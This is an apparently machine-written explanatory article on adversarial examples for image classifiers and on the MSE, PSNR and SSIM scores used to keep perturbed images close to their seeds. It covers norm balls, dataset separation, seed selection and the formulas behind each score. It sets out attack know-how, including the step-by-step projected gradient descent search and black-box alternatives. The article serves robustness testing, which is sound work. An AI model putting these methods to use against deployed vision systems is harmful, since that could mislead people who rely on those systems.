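# Keeping adversarial examples close to real images with MSE, PSNR and SSIM

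## Adversarial examples, seed images and the data manifold

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model misclassifies it, although its true label has not changed. With images, the alteration usually consists of small changes to the pixels. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes a typical case in which a network correctly labels a photograph of a panda but mislabels a second picture that looks the same to the human eye. A search for adversarial examples starts from a correctly classified image, called the seed. The perturbation is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the altered image and the seed.

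Engineers search for adversarial examples to find a model's weak points before it goes into use, and examples the model is likely to encounter are more useful to them. An image covered in coloured static may fool a model that reads road signs, but such images seldom appear on the road. Some testing methods therefore search only for altered images that still resemble the seed image. They measure the resemblance with standard image-quality scores: mean squared error (MSE), which averages the squared pixel differences; peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which restates MSE in decibels; and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern. They treat a good score as a sign that the altered image is likely to occur among real images.

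Adversarial examples are older than deep learning. Researchers were using them to fool simple spam filters by 2004, according to a guide to attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards agency. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered varied photographs until AlexNet, a well-known image network of the time, labelled every one "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The effect depends on more than the size of the change. When the same researchers added random noise to small images of handwritten digits, so heavy that a person could hardly read them, about half were still labelled correctly. Perturbations about sixteen times weaker, chosen to mislead one particular network,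 made that network mislabel every image.

### Images as points in pixel space

A digital colour image is a list of numbers. Each pixel has three, for the strength of red, green and blue, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. A 32 by 32 image therefore has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a single point in a 3,072-dimensional space called pixel space. This space contains every possible 32 by 32 image, including meaningless ones. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has images of this size. Researchers commonly use ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand classes, at 224 by 224 pixels, which gives 150,528 coordinates.

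A classifier is a function on this space. It takes the coordinates of a point and returns one score for each label. The scores add up to 1, so people read them as probabilities. The classifier predicts the label with the highest score.

To speak of a small change, one needs a distance between points. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the two that matter most here. The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance: square the difference in each coordinate, add up the squares and take the root. The L-infinity distance is the largest difference in any one coordinate. In symbols, for a seed x and an altered image x′:

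L2 = √( Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² )  L-infinity = max |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|

L2 and L-infinity distance can rank two images differently. Changing one coordinate of a 32 by 32 colour image from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 by both measures. Shifting all 3,072 coordinates of the original image by 8/255, or eight brightness steps, gives an L-infinity distance of only about 0.03 but an L2 distance of about 1.74, because the many small changes add up. The image with one changed coordinate is therefore closer to the original by L2 but much farther by L-infinity.

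A norm ball is the set of all images within a fixed distance of the seed. L-infinity distance, the more common choice, limits how much each pixel value may change but not how many may change. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers built to resist adversarial examples, uses an L-infinity radius of 8/255 or an L2 radius of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and an L-infinity radius of 4/255 for ImageNet. Even a ball with a small radius contains a huge number of images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and if each may move up or down by as much as eight steps, it has up to 17 possible settings. The ball then holds up to 17 to the power 3,072 different images, a number with nearly 3,800 digits.

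### Searching the ball

Nobody can check that many images one by one, so a search needs a measure of how near the model is to a mistake. The prediction loss is such a measure. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning*, define it as the highest score that the model gives any wrong label, minus its score for the true one:

J(f(x′), y) = max over i ≠ y of ( fᵢ(x′) − f_y(x′) )

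Here y is the true label and fᵢ(x′) is the score for label i. Suppose a picture of a cat scores 0.60 for "cat" and 0.30 for "dog". The prediction loss is −0.30. If a perturbation changes the scores to 0.45 and 0.50, the loss rises to +0.05 and the model classifies the picture as "dog". A positive loss means the image is misclassified, provided the picture still shows a cat, which the small radius of the ball is supposed to guarantee.

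A searcher's next steps depend on their access to the model. White-box access includes the model's parameters and its gradients, which measure how the output would change if each input value increased slightly. Black-box access gives only the model's outputs for submitted images, as with a commercial online service. NIST divides black-box attacks into those that receive the model's scores, which are needed to compute the prediction loss, and those that receive only its final label. A searcher may also have partial access, for example knowing the model's design but not its parameters.

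The standard white-box search is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as a benchmark attack. In its L-infinity form it works like this:

1. Start at a random point inside the norm ball around the seed.
2. Compute the gradient of the model's training loss, a number that grows as the score for the true label falls. For every pixel value, this tells whether raising or lowering it would make the model's answer worse.
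3. Move every pixel value a small fixed step in the harmful direction.
4. Pull any value that has left the ball, or the range from 0 to 1, back to the nearest permitted value. Then return to step 2, and stop when the label changes or the allotted steps run out.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is called "descent" even though it increases the loss, because it runs the usual training method on the loss with its sign reversed. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, even though the end points lay far apart. A single ball can thus hold many different images that fool a model about equally well. A tester who cares about appearance has some choice among them, but PGD itself treats every point in the ball as equally acceptable.

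A black-box attack can estimate gradients by querying the target model many times, or it can build a substitute model and find adversarial examples for it that may also fool the target. Genetic algorithms, which repeatedly select and vary the best candidates in a population of altered images, don't need gradients.

Ordinary classifiers have almost no defence against a white-box search. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, cite a CIFAR-10 network that classifies 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly and 0% under attack at radius 8/255. Training a classifier to resist attack helps, but still leaves a wide gap between clean and attacked accuracy. One such ImageNet classifier in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) drops from 79.1% on clean images to 53.1% under AutoAttack,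 a standard set of four attacks, at radius 4/255. Such figures, if anything, overstate robustness, because a failed search does not prove that the ball contains no adversarial examples.

### The data manifold

Real images take up a tiny part of pixel space. A 32 by 32 grid filled with random colours looks like static, and one could generate such grids for a lifetime without producing a recognisable cat. Researchers commonly assume that the part of pixel space containing real images has a particular shape.

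The data manifold is a thin region of pixel space, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels, near which real images are assumed to lie. It is like a gently curved sheet of paper hanging in a room. The room has three dimensions, but two numbers are enough to locate a point on the sheet. Real images are like dots on the sheet. One can move from a photograph to a slightly brighter version of it, or to a view of the same object from a slightly different angle, without leaving the sheet. Even a short step off the sheet leads to pictures that no camera would take.

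One can estimate how many dimensions the sheet has by counting neighbours. On a line, doubling the distance from a point doubles the number of neighbours within that distance; on a flat sheet it quadruples the number, and in d dimensions it multiplies it by 2 to the power d. Pope, Zhu and colleagues applied this idea to the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours in a dataset in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021). They estimated between 13 and 26 dimensions for CIFAR-10 and between 26 and 43 for ImageNet, depending on how many neighbours they counted. To test the method, they made artificial dog pictures with a generator in which only ten input numbers could vary, and the estimate settled around ten. Salvatore and colleagues used another neighbour-based estimate and got about 20 dimensions for the natural images of a single CIFAR-10 class.

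The exact figures vary with the method, but the gap between a few dozen and 3,072 is far too large for that to matter. Pope and colleagues call the hypothesis that real images lie on a manifold controversial, but judge that the evidence supports it at least approximately. It remains a common starting point. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026), for example, builds an attack on it.

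An image is on-manifold if it lies on the manifold, or on an estimate of it, and off-manifold if it lies away from it. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) illustrates the difference with handwritten characters. Certain background pixels have the same value in every image in its dataset, so a perturbation that puts faint grey specks there takes the image off the manifold. A perturbation that changes the pen stroke, say by removing the tail of an "8", keeps the image on the manifold because the result is still plausible handwriting. Both images can be adversarial examples. But a stroke can also change so much that a "5" becomes a "6", and a model that then answers "6" is correct. Stutz and colleagues therefore require that the original label of an on-manifold adversarial example still be the most probable one under the true distribution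 of the data.

From any seed image, only a few dozen directions run along the manifold and thousands lead away from it, so a random perturbation would point almost entirely off the manifold. Adversarial perturbations are not random, so experiments are needed to find out whether they leave it too. Stutz and colleagues concluded that ordinary adversarial perturbations do leave the manifold.

### Close, probable, unaltered to the eye

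An altered image can have three distinct properties that people often speak of as one: it can be close to its seed, it can be probable under the data distribution, and it can look unaltered to a person.

An adversarial example's closeness to its seed is calculated by applying a distance measure to the two images. The result does not depend on any other image or on human judgment.

An image's probability depends on all the images that the model might receive, so the seed has no special status. A photograph of a different cat may be just as probable as the seed even if every pixel differs. Huang and colleagues use two distributions. The global distribution describes how common different kinds of image are, and they estimate it over compressed features instead of raw pixels. The local distribution describes how probable each image is within the norm ball of one seed. It is harder to estimate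 because a training set alone holds too little information about the pixels inside a single ball.

A perturbation is imperceptible when people cannot tell altered images from unaltered ones, which can depend on the screen, the viewing time and whether the original is there for comparison. Some perturbations are too small for anyone to see. Carlini and Wagner could make an ImageNet network misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, the smallest change the file format allows. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) also describes some early ImageNet examples as indistinguishable from their originals to the human eye.

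Small pixel distance, high probability under the data distribution and visual similarity to the original do not always occur together. Shifting a finely detailed photograph sideways by one pixel leaves it looking the same and just as probable, but its distance from the original in pixel space can be large. Adding a faint grey dot to the blank corner of a scanned digit is a very small change by L2 distance, and a person might or might not notice it, but if that corner is always blank in the dataset, the resulting image has a probability close to zero.

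In practice, researchers measure how close an altered image is to its seed and assume that a close image is also probable and looks unaltered. Mądry and colleagues chose their norm ball to capture perceptual similarity, and Stutz and colleagues describe their own pixel limit as "meant to ensure perceptual similarity". *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a 2025 survey by Guo, Qian and colleagues, lists PSNR and SSIM among the measures of imperceptibility. Huang and colleagues use MSE, PSNR or SSIM in their search in place of the local distribution, though they grant that these metrics are "by no means" the same thing. All three are full-reference metrics, which compare the altered image only with its original and involve no observers. The assumption that closeness to the seed ensures the other two properties can be tested at every stage of the work, starting with the choice of the seed and the radius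 around it.

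## Choosing the seed and how far from it to search

Before searching, a tester has to choose the seeds and the size of the norm ball around each one. The right choices depend on why the tester wants altered images to stay close to their seeds.

### Why stay close

The most practical reason to stay close to the seed is labelling. Counting a model's mistakes requires the right answers, and paying people to label the images a search creates is slow and expensive. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) presents the norm ball as a way to avoid this work. If an altered image is close enough to a labelled one, the tester can copy the label across. Goodfellow calls it a common misconception that perturbations need to be small so that people won't see them. A tester who only wants to copy labels should use the largest radius that still preserves the class, because a larger ball tests the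 model on more images.

The choice of distance matters here too. Goodfellow compared pairs of different digits from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The closest pair by L2 distance was a 4 and a 9, which were 2.83 apart. Adding random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel to a 4 produced an image that was still clearly a 4 but was 4.8 from the original. By L2 distance, then, a different digit was closer than a noisy copy of the same one. L-infinity distance gave the correct order, with 0.3 for the noisy copy and at least 0.76 for any pair of different digits. The comparison left out the 1s because many of them look like 7s.

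Searching without a radius can return images that the seed's label no longer fits. Huang and colleagues tried a method that draws new images from a generative model and ignores their distance from the seed. On MNIST, its supposed adversarial examples had an average L-infinity distance of 0.558 from their seeds. Some were hard to read as any digit, and one that began as a 7 looked like a 1.

Another reason, Huang and colleagues argue, is that testers waste effort on adversarial examples that a model will very rarely receive. They tested this by retraining classifiers on 50,000 adversarial examples found around 10,000 seeds. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, classifiers retrained on examples chosen for closeness correctly labelled 91% of a fresh set of adversarial examples, against 70% for those retrained on examples from PGD. The fresh set was also chosen for closeness,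 which favoured their method. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell to 81% with the close examples and to 64% with PGD's, a difference that this bias does not explain.

A close adversarial example looks like an ordinary photograph, but the model may almost never meet that exact pattern of changes in use. When Huang and colleagues ran PGD on randomly chosen CIFAR-10 seeds, it found an adversarial example around every one. They estimated that only about one image in a million in the ball around such a seed fooled the model, if the logarithms they report are natural ones. Ordinary camera noise would almost never produce one. Finding such an example shows that the model's answer is fragile near a realistic image, but it doesn't show that the model will fail in use.

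The remaining reason is that attackers may want their changes to go unnoticed. This applies when a person also looks at the image, but many attackers face no such check. Goodfellow expects real attacks to fall outside the norm ball and gives the example of a stop sign that researchers physically altered. An attacker can also look for a single input that works and send it repeatedly. Software can also detect changes that people don't notice. Simple statistical detectors in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) missed fewer than 9% of the CIFAR-10 images altered with PGD, though they missed up to 55% of those altered with Carlini and Wagner's attack.

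The usual reply is that closeness suits reliability testing better than security testing, because an engineer who wants to know how often a sign reader will fail has no opponent choosing the inputs. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that a self-driving car will mostly come across regular street signs. This is reasonable, but inputs can differ greatly from familiar ones even without an attacker. Goodfellow once photographed an apple in a mesh bag, and a leading vision model of the time tagged it only as "material". A reliability tester would want to find that failure, but a search inside norm balls could do so only if some seed already showed fruit in a bag.

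### Setting the radius from the gap between classes

If the ball is mainly meant to carry the seed's label, its radius should be small enough that no image of another class falls inside. One can look for such a limit by finding the smallest distance between any two images in a dataset that have different labels. If that distance is at least 2r, the dataset is r-separated. The threshold is 2r because the tester draws a ball around every seed. If the radius is below r, balls around a cat and a dog cannot overlap, so no image receives both labels.

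Yang and colleagues introduced the property and measured it on four datasets, using exact nearest-neighbour search with L-infinity distance. One of the datasets, Restricted ImageNet, contains selected ImageNet pictures in nine broad classes. The table compares half of each gap with the radii that researchers commonly use and those that Huang and colleagues chose.

| Dataset | Smallest gap between classes in training data | Half the gap (r) | Common radius | Radius in Huang and colleagues |
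|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 | 0.03 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 | 0.03 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.005 | not used |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | not measured | – | – | 0.08 |
| CelebA (celebrity faces) | not measured | – | – | 0.05 |

The gaps between test images and training images of another class were slightly larger, from 0.110 for SVHN to 0.812 for MNIST.

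These figures depend on cleaning the data first. One SVHN image appeared twice in the training set, labelled once as "1" and once as "5", which made the gap zero. Another close pair included a digit with an obviously wrong label. Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 images to get 0.094. In Restricted ImageNet they found three duplicated pictures, each labelled once as a cat and once as a dog. Anyone who repeats the measurement on new data should expect similar errors, and a single wrong label can determine the minimum.

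Later papers sometimes overstate the margin. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) and *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) both put r at three to seven times the usual radius. In the original measurements, the full gap, 2r, is three to seven times that radius. For SVHN, r is only about one and a half times the usual radius, so a tester who relied on the higher ratio could choose a radius of 0.09 and draw overlapping balls around images of different digits.

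Huang and colleagues say they calculated their radii from the r-separation distance. But for MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, their values are the radii already common in the field, rounded, rather than half the measured gaps. The gaps therefore only show that the usual radius is not too large. For Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, they give radii but not the measured gaps, so a reader cannot check this.

New data might not be separated. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) examined thirteen datasets and found that five contained examples with very similar features but different labels. In the worst of these, removing enough examples to make the rest separated left only 68% of them.

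### Why the gap does not guarantee the label

A short proof seems to settle how far from the seed to search. If the classes are at least 2r apart, any point within r of a seed is within r of the seed's class and, by the triangle inequality, at least 2r − r = r from every other class. A rule that gives each point the label of the nearest class will therefore give the whole ball the seed's label, with ties only at the edge. Yang and colleagues used this argument to show that a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust.

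The proof requires a gap between all possible images of different classes, but the gap was measured only on collected images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that close pairs must at least be rare, since the test sets contain almost none. But a search looks for unusual points instead of sampling at random, so it may well reach an image missing from the dataset, such as a cat that looks like a dog. The proof also concerns which class is nearest in pixel space, and people don't classify images that way. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) uses the term misalignment for images that lie nearer to an image of another class than to one of their own, which can happen even in a fully separated dataset.

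In an appendix, Yang and colleagues shuffled the labels at random and measured the gaps again. The smallest gap in the training data fell from 0.737 to 0.231 for MNIST and from 0.212 to 0.125 for CIFAR-10. Both new gaps are still more than twice the usual radius, so a dataset with meaningless labels would pass the same check, which casts further doubt on what the gaps measure. Much of the separation arises because two different images nearly always differ a good deal in at least one pixel value, and one such difference is enough to make the L-infinity distance large.

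Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, searched for images inside the ball whose true label had changed. Their program took an MNIST digit, found the closest training digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original without changing any pixel by more than a fixed limit. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed in with untouched ones. The researchers counted an altered digit as a success when at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label.

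At a radius of 0.3, which is below half the measured gap, 21% of the automatic alterations and 26% of the handmade ones succeeded. None of the untouched digits changed label. At 0.4, just above half the gap, 37% of the automatic alterations and 88% of the handmade ones succeeded. The handmade results suggest that the program missed many label changes that a person could find. This experiment did not test Huang and colleagues' much smaller MNIST radius of 0.1.

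In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked a highly robust CIFAR-10 classifier at 8/255, the radius in common use for colour photographs and less than a third of half the gap. The classifier got 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images wrong. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that can read images, then tried to label those 2,629. The researchers accepted an image as valid if two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By that standard, 727 images no longer fitted their original label. In 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the classifier.

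Those 727 are 28% of the apparent failures, so a tester who copied every label would have overstated the classifier's error rate. The share would probably be lower for ordinary models, which change their answers after slight, meaningless perturbations, whereas Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier findings that attacks on robust networks produce images that also mislead people. Some of the images were already hard, since the classifier got about 630 of the 10,000 wrong without any attack. Still, people's average accuracy was 25% lower on the altered versions than on the originals, so the attack itself caused many of their errors.

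Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect distance measure is as hard as the original classification task. A perfect, or aligned, distance places every image with the seed's label closer to the seed than any image with a different label. Anyone who had one could classify a new image without error by finding its nearest labelled neighbour, and would no longer need the model. The argument applies to any measure of similarity, including scores built on MSE or SSIM.

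It is therefore best to search no farther from the seed than half the measured gap, because larger balls around images of different classes can overlap and give the same image contradictory labels. Within that limit, the seed's label usually still fits the altered image, but not always, and the more robust the model, the more its apparent failures need a human check. To reduce the work, a tester can ask people to label only a sample of the images that fooled the model.

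### Selecting seeds

Many testers pick seeds at random from a test set. Huang and colleagues instead look for images that are typical of the data and that the model handles weakly. They judge typicality by the global distribution. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. Compress the images with a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder reduces each image to a few numbers, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from them. For every image the encoder returns a central value and a spread. The compressed versions have 4 numbers for SVHN and Fashion-MNIST, 8 for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 32 for CelebA.
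2. Estimate how crowded each part of this compressed space is. Place a bell curve on every training image, centred on its central value and as wide as its spread, and average all the curves. The average is high where many similar images lie.
3. Compute a predictor of weak robustness for each candidate seed.
4. Put the density and the predictor on the same scale and multiply them. Rank the candidates by the product, and keep as many from the top as the budget allows.

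The third step uses a predictor because measuring robustness directly would mean searching each ball for adversarial examples, which is the expense that the selection is supposed to save. There are two versions:

S_grad = ‖∇ₓ J(f(x), y)‖∞  S_sep = min over x̂ with a different label of ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖∞

S_grad is the largest entry in the gradient of the prediction loss at the seed. A large value means a small change in some pixel would quickly push the model towards a mistake. Computing S_grad requires white-box access. S_sep is the smallest distance between the model's scores for the seed and its scores for any image with a different label, so it can be computed from the model's outputs alone. If the model gives a cat picture almost the same scores as some dog picture, S_sep is small and the cat picture is probably a weak seed.

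To check the predictors, Huang and colleagues estimated the true robustness of 1,000 balls in each dataset. Absolute correlations with robustness ranged from 0.60 to 0.75 for S_grad and from 0.56 to 0.79 for S_sep. The predictors are therefore useful for ranking balls, though S_sep leaves about 40% to 70% of the variation in robustness unexplained.

A low S_sep marks a weak seed, so the score needs to be inverted before it is multiplied by density. The published steps omit this inversion, and a tester who followed them literally would select typical images that the model handles well. Huang and colleagues' chosen seeds are in fact weak, so their own calculation presumably included the inversion.

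They compared 100 chosen seeds with 100 random ones, repeating the selection 100 times. In the table, R is the share of the ball that the model labels correctly, so the closer log(1 − R) is to zero, the more mistakes the model makes.

| Dataset | Density, random seeds | Density, chosen seeds | log(1 − R), random seeds | log(1 − R), chosen seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0034 | 0.0293 | −64.67 | −22.12 |
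| Fashion-MNIST | 0.0033 | 0.0226 | −14.98 | −1.24 |
| SVHN | 0.0032 | 0.0132 | −53.34 | −8.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0033 | 0.0397 | −13.77 | −2.49 |
| CelebA | 0.0034 | 0.0118 | −17.68 | −1.59 |

The chosen seeds were between 3.5 and 12 times as dense as the random ones. This was bound to happen because the same density estimate was used to choose the seeds and to score them. The difference in robustness is better evidence because it comes from a separate estimator, not the predictor. Taking the logarithms as natural, the CIFAR-10 model mislabelled about 8% of the images around a typical chosen seed, compared with one in a million around a random seed. At 8%, undirected noise could plausibly cause a failure in use. On MNIST, the model made almost no mistakes even around the chosen seeds.

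DeepGini and distance-based surprise adequacy, two existing methods for prioritising test images, selected seeds with lower density than randomly chosen ones and about the same robustness. Huang and colleagues explain that these methods favour images the model is likely to misclassify even before they are perturbed, and that such images tend to be outliers.

Better seeds also helped other searches. On MNIST, PGD found adversarial examples around 42% of random seeds and 79% of chosen ones, while Huang and colleagues' local search, a genetic algorithm, found them around 21% and 68%. On CIFAR-10, both methods already succeeded around every random seed, so choosing seeds could not raise the success rate.

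The density estimate is less well supported than the robustness results. Huang and colleagues clustered the compressed images and scored how well the clusters matched the true labels, on a scale from 0 to 1. MNIST scored 0.565, CIFAR-10 0.105 and SVHN less than 0.02. The four numbers in a compressed image evidently hold little information about which digit a house-number photograph shows, so a "typical" SVHN seed may be typical mainly in its colour or lighting.

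A success rate of 68% around seeds picked for weakness does not estimate how often the model fails overall. To estimate that, the tester needs the robustness of many regions, each weighted by how often inputs from it occur. Favouring dense regions also leaves rare inputs untested, including classes with few images. The density describes the training set, and Huang and colleagues assume that images in use follow the same distribution. They leave the case where the distributions differ to future work.

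## Computing MSE, PSNR and SSIM

The radius a tester chooses limits how much any pixel value in a candidate image can differ from the seed's. Images within this radius can still look quite different from each other. One may be slightly brighter than the seed all over, while another has visible grain. MSE, PSNR and SSIM each express how close an altered image is to its seed as a single number, which can be used in a search to choose among these images.

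| Metric | Range when pixel values run from 0 to 1 | Score for identical images | Closer images score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 0 to 1 | 0 | lower |
| PSNR | 0 decibels (dB) upwards, without limit | infinite | higher |
| SSIM | −1 to 1 | 1 | higher |

### MSE

To compute MSE, subtract one image from the other value by value, square every difference and take the average:

MSE = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

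Here n is the number of pixel values, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, trace MSE to Carl Friedrich Gauss, who noted that it was a convenient but arbitrary measure of real loss. MSE has no settings to choose, takes very little computing, and has a simple gradient. By 2009 it had dominated signal processing for more than fifty years, and they suggest that people used it partly because everyone else did.

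The sum in the formula is the squared L2 distance, so MSE = L2² / n. MSE and L2 distance give the same ranking for images of the same size. The common L2 radius of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 is equivalent to an MSE limit of 0.25 / 3,072, or about 0.00008. Like L2 distance, MSE can be lower for one extreme change than for many slight ones.

MSE depends only on the sizes of the differences, not on their positions, their signs or the content of the seed. Wang and Bovik add 20 brightness steps to every pixel in one copy of a photograph, and randomly add or subtract 20 steps at each pixel in another. Both copies have an MSE of 400 on the 0 to 255 scale, but the first just looks brighter while the second is covered in grain. They also rearrange the pixels of a clean image and its noisy copy in the same way, sorting them by brightness. The MSE between the two stays the same, but the noise is much more obvious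 after sorting because no detail is left to hide it.

### PSNR

PSNR compares the largest possible pixel value, MAX, with the typical size of the perturbation:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀( MAX² / MSE )

With pixel values from 0 to 1, MAX is 1 and the PSNR formula reduces to −10 log₁₀(MSE). Dividing the MSE by 10 adds 10 dB, and halving every pixel difference adds about 6 dB. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes PSNR as the first metric that people used for image and video quality.

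PSNR always falls as MSE rises, so ranking any set of altered images by either measure gives the same order, and reporting both for one image is redundant. Wang and Bovik note that PSNR is useful when images have different pixel ranges but otherwise adds no information.

MSE and PSNR can rank two methods differently when averaged over several images, because the logarithm in PSNR changes how much each image counts. A few nearly untouched images can raise an average PSNR a good deal. Suppose one method produces two images with MSEs of 0.0001 and 0.01, and another produces two with 0.002 each. The first method has the better average PSNR, 30 dB against 27 dB, but the worse average MSE, about 0.005 against 0.002.

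It is easy to set MAX to the wrong value. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1 but the code sets MAX to 255, every PSNR comes out 48 dB too high.

The cap on pixel changes already guarantees a certain PSNR. If no value moves by more than r, no squared difference exceeds r², and neither does their average. Therefore:

PSNR ≥ −20 log₁₀(r)

The table applies this to the radii that Huang and colleagues chose and to the usual ImageNet radius.

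| Radius r | Dataset | Lowest possible PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | MNIST | 20.0 dB |
| 0.08 | Fashion-MNIST | 21.9 dB |
| 0.05 | CelebA | 26.0 dB |
| 0.03 | SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 30.5 dB |
| 4/255 | ImageNet | 36.1 dB |

An image reaches this minimum only if every value changes by the full r. Random noise spread evenly between −r and r has an MSE of r²/3, which puts its PSNR 4.8 dB above the minimum, or about 35.2 dB on average at a radius of 0.03. A reported PSNR of 31 dB at that radius is therefore close to the lowest possible. A PSNR requirement restricts the search only if it is higher than the minimum in the table.

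A high PSNR does not guarantee that every pixel stays within the per-pixel cap. Turning one black pixel white in an otherwise untouched 32 by 32 image gives a PSNR of 30.1 dB, although that pixel has changed as much as possible. A tester who wants to rule out such dots needs the cap as well as the PSNR.

### How SSIM works

In *Image Quality Assessment*, Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004) introduced SSIM because images with equal MSE can look very different. They altered a photograph of boats in five ways, each with an MSE of 210 for pixel values from 0 to 255, or a PSNR of about 24.9 dB. The SSIM scores were 0.990 for a brighter version, 0.917 for stretched contrast, 0.775 for scattered black and white dots, 0.705 for blur and 0.695 for heavy JPEG compression.

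Their reasoning was that human vision has adapted to pick out the structure of objects, which stays the same when the lighting changes. Stretching the contrast of a photograph is easy to notice, but one can nearly undo it, so it destroys little information about the scene. Blur and compression remove detail for good. SSIM therefore measures brightness, contrast and pattern separately, as follows:

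1. Place a small window at the same position in both images. Compute the mean pixel value in each (μ and μ′), the standard deviation in each (σ and σ′), and the covariance (cov), which is positive when the two sets of values rise and fall together.
2. Compare the means, the standard deviations and the patterns:

   luminance = (2μμ′ + C₁) / (μ² + μ′² + C₁)

   contrast = (2σσ′ + C₂) / (σ² + σ′² + C₂)

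   structure = (cov + C₃) / (σσ′ + C₃)

3. Multiply the three results to get the score for this window.
4. Move the window by one pixel and repeat until it has covered the image. The average of all the window scores is the SSIM of the image.

The luminance term is 1 when the two means are equal and falls as they move apart. The contrast term does the same for the standard deviations. The structure term is nearly the ordinary correlation coefficient, so it is close to 1 for matching patterns, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 when light and dark are swapped. SSIM can therefore be negative. Huang and colleagues give its range as 0 to 1, and code that relies on that range could fail on a strongly distorted image.

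With the usual choice of C₃ = C₂/2, the contrast and structure terms merge and the formula becomes shorter:

SSIM = [ (2μμ′ + C₁) / (μ² + μ′² + C₁) ] × [ (2cov + C₂) / (σ² + σ′² + C₂) ]

*MB-SSIM* (Reznik, 2026) splits each image into a blurred copy, made of the window means, and a fine-detail copy, made of the differences from those means. SSIM is approximately the product of two similarity scores, one for the blurred copies and one for the fine-detail copies. Over a range of distortions, this product stays within about 0.015 of the real SSIM.

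The standard SSIM window is 11 by 11 pixels, with Gaussian weights (standard deviation 1.5 pixels) so that the centre counts most. An earlier version used an unweighted 8 by 8 square, which left blocky patterns in the map of local scores. Wang and colleagues computed SSIM locally because content varies across an image and the eye sees only a small area sharply at a time. This makes sense for the photographs they used, typically 768 by 512 pixels, but in a 32 by 32 image the window spans about a third of the width, so the scores are hardly local.

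The standard values for SSIM's constants are C₁ = (0.01 × MAX)² and C₂ = (0.03 × MAX)², or 0.0001 and 0.0009 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. They keep the fractions stable when the window is almost black or almost uniform and the rest of the denominator approaches zero. The universal quality index, SSIM's predecessor, had no such constants and gave erratic scores in flat areas. Wang and colleagues call their values "somewhat arbitrary" and found that SSIM's performance hardly depended on them. But Reznik found that in a variant that splits the image into more than two levels of detail, the stabilising constant affected agreement with viewers' ratings more than any other setting.

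The SSIM formula compares two single-channel images. Some testers convert colour images to greyscale first. Others compute SSIM separately for red, green and blue and average the results. *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (Hameed and György, 2021) uses this average to limit an attack.

### One MSE, three SSIM scores

SSIM can vary even when MSE stays the same, as three small patches illustrate. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, SSIM uses its standard constants, and the MSE is 0.0009 for each patch, which gives a PSNR of 30.5 dB.

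Take first a patch with a mean of 0.5, and add 0.03 to every pixel. The contrast and pattern stay the same, so only the luminance term changes:

(2 × 0.5 × 0.53 + 0.0001) / (0.5² + 0.53² + 0.0001) = 0.5301 / 0.5310 ≈ 0.998

Now take a textured patch, such as gravel, with a variance of 0.04, and add random noise with a variance of 0.0009. The noise averages out to zero, so the mean stays the same. It is also uncorrelated with the texture, so the covariance stays at 0.04 while the variance of the altered patch rises to 0.0409:

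(2 × 0.04 + 0.0009) / (0.04 + 0.0409 + 0.0009) = 0.0809 / 0.0818 ≈ 0.989

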